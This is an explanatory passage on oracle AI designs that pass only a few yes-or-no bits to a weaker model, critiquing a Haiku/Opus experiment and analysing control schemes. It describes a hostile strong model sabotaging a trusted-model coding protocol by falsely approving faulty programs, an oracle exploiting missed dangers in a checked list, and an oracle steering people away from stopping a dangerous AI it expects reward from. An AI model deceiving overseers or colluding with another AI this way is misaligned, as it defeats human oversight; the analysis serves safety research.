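Across all eight tests, Haiku solved about 118 of the 557 problems with Opus's answers and about 107 with its own. Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its work rather than from the ten bits that Opus supplied. The 72 per cent figure also comes from only 12 problems.

The paper concludes that Opus's answers matter more on the harder tests, but the control gives little support for this. Opus's answers added at most 1.5 percentage points there, and Haiku did worse with them on competition mathematics. The gains were larger when Opus also wrote the questions, which raised the programming result to 51.5 per cent. However, the questions would then have to leave the data centre too, so the total would be far more than ten bits.

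Opus also had access to the correct solution when it answered. The paper describes the control as identical except for who answers, so Haiku may have had access to the solution too when it answered its own questions. If so, the control doesn't show how much Haiku could have achieved alone.

In 31 per cent of the successful cases, Opus answered "yes" to every question. In another 37 per cent, it mostly agreed but exposed one or two mistakes, such as a misreading of "10 times more" in a word problem. Correcting a misreading takes very few bits because Haiku can already do the rest of the calculation.

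Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped little, because Haiku often asked about the wrong things. On programming problems, for example, it asked about style and missed the bug. The paper is too pessimistic in claiming that no series of yes-or-no questions could help a small model find the first five decimal places of √17. Repeatedly halving the range between 4 and 5 would find them in 17 questions, although ten would not be enough.

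Rinberg and colleagues warn that their method does not prevent dangerous queries. If a weak model's attempt at a dangerous task contains one mistake, a single "no" from a strong model could be enough to fix it. They also note that an attacker who can use the strong model could extract more proprietary information per bit in this way.

A reader of their post suggested using the arrangement to control a strong model that might be hostile. A weaker, trusted model would write all the code and ask the strong model yes-or-no questions. The reader thought it would be extremely hard for the strong model to get a backdoor into the code. This is plausible, because ten answers can select among at most 1,024 programs, all written by the trusted model. But the strong model could still do harm by answering "yes" when the trusted model asks whether a faulty program is correct.

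### Checking every option

People can also check every option on a short list before the oracle chooses one. The safety argument then no longer depends on the number of bits. With 16 options, the oracle can still send four bits, but none of the answers causes harm if the checks are right. This is a form of elimination that removes the dangerous outcomes and leaves the channel open.

Checking every option becomes impractical as the list grows. At one hour per option, one person can check 16 options in two working days and 1,024 in about six months, but a million would take about 500 years. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong gives the example of choosing among a million AI safety projects. The answer would contain only about 20 bits, but nobody could carefully check all the projects. Armstrong also acknowledges that restricting an oracle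 makes it less useful, because users can't discuss a question with it or ask what an answer means.

A longer list also gives a hostile oracle more mistakes to exploit. Suppose each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing a serious danger. A random choice from the list would then be dangerous 1 per cent of the time. With 16 options, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous, and a hostile oracle will choose that option if it recognises the danger. With 1,024 options, at least one is almost certain to be dangerous.

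A hostile oracle can do damage even when it chooses from a list of harmless options. A commenter on *Contest* imagined that a dangerous AI was about to emerge and that one option on the list would lead people to stop it. If the oracle expected a reward from that AI, it would recommend a different option. Every option might have passed its check, because the harm comes from not choosing the one that was needed.

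The people checking the list therefore have to ask whether they could accept each option even if it were the worst one available. A laboratory deciding which of 16 approved experiments to run next could probably accept any of them, since a hostile oracle could do little more than waste its time. A company asking whether a new AI system is safe to release can't accept either answer in this way, because a false "yes" is dangerous and the company doesn't know whether "yes" is true.
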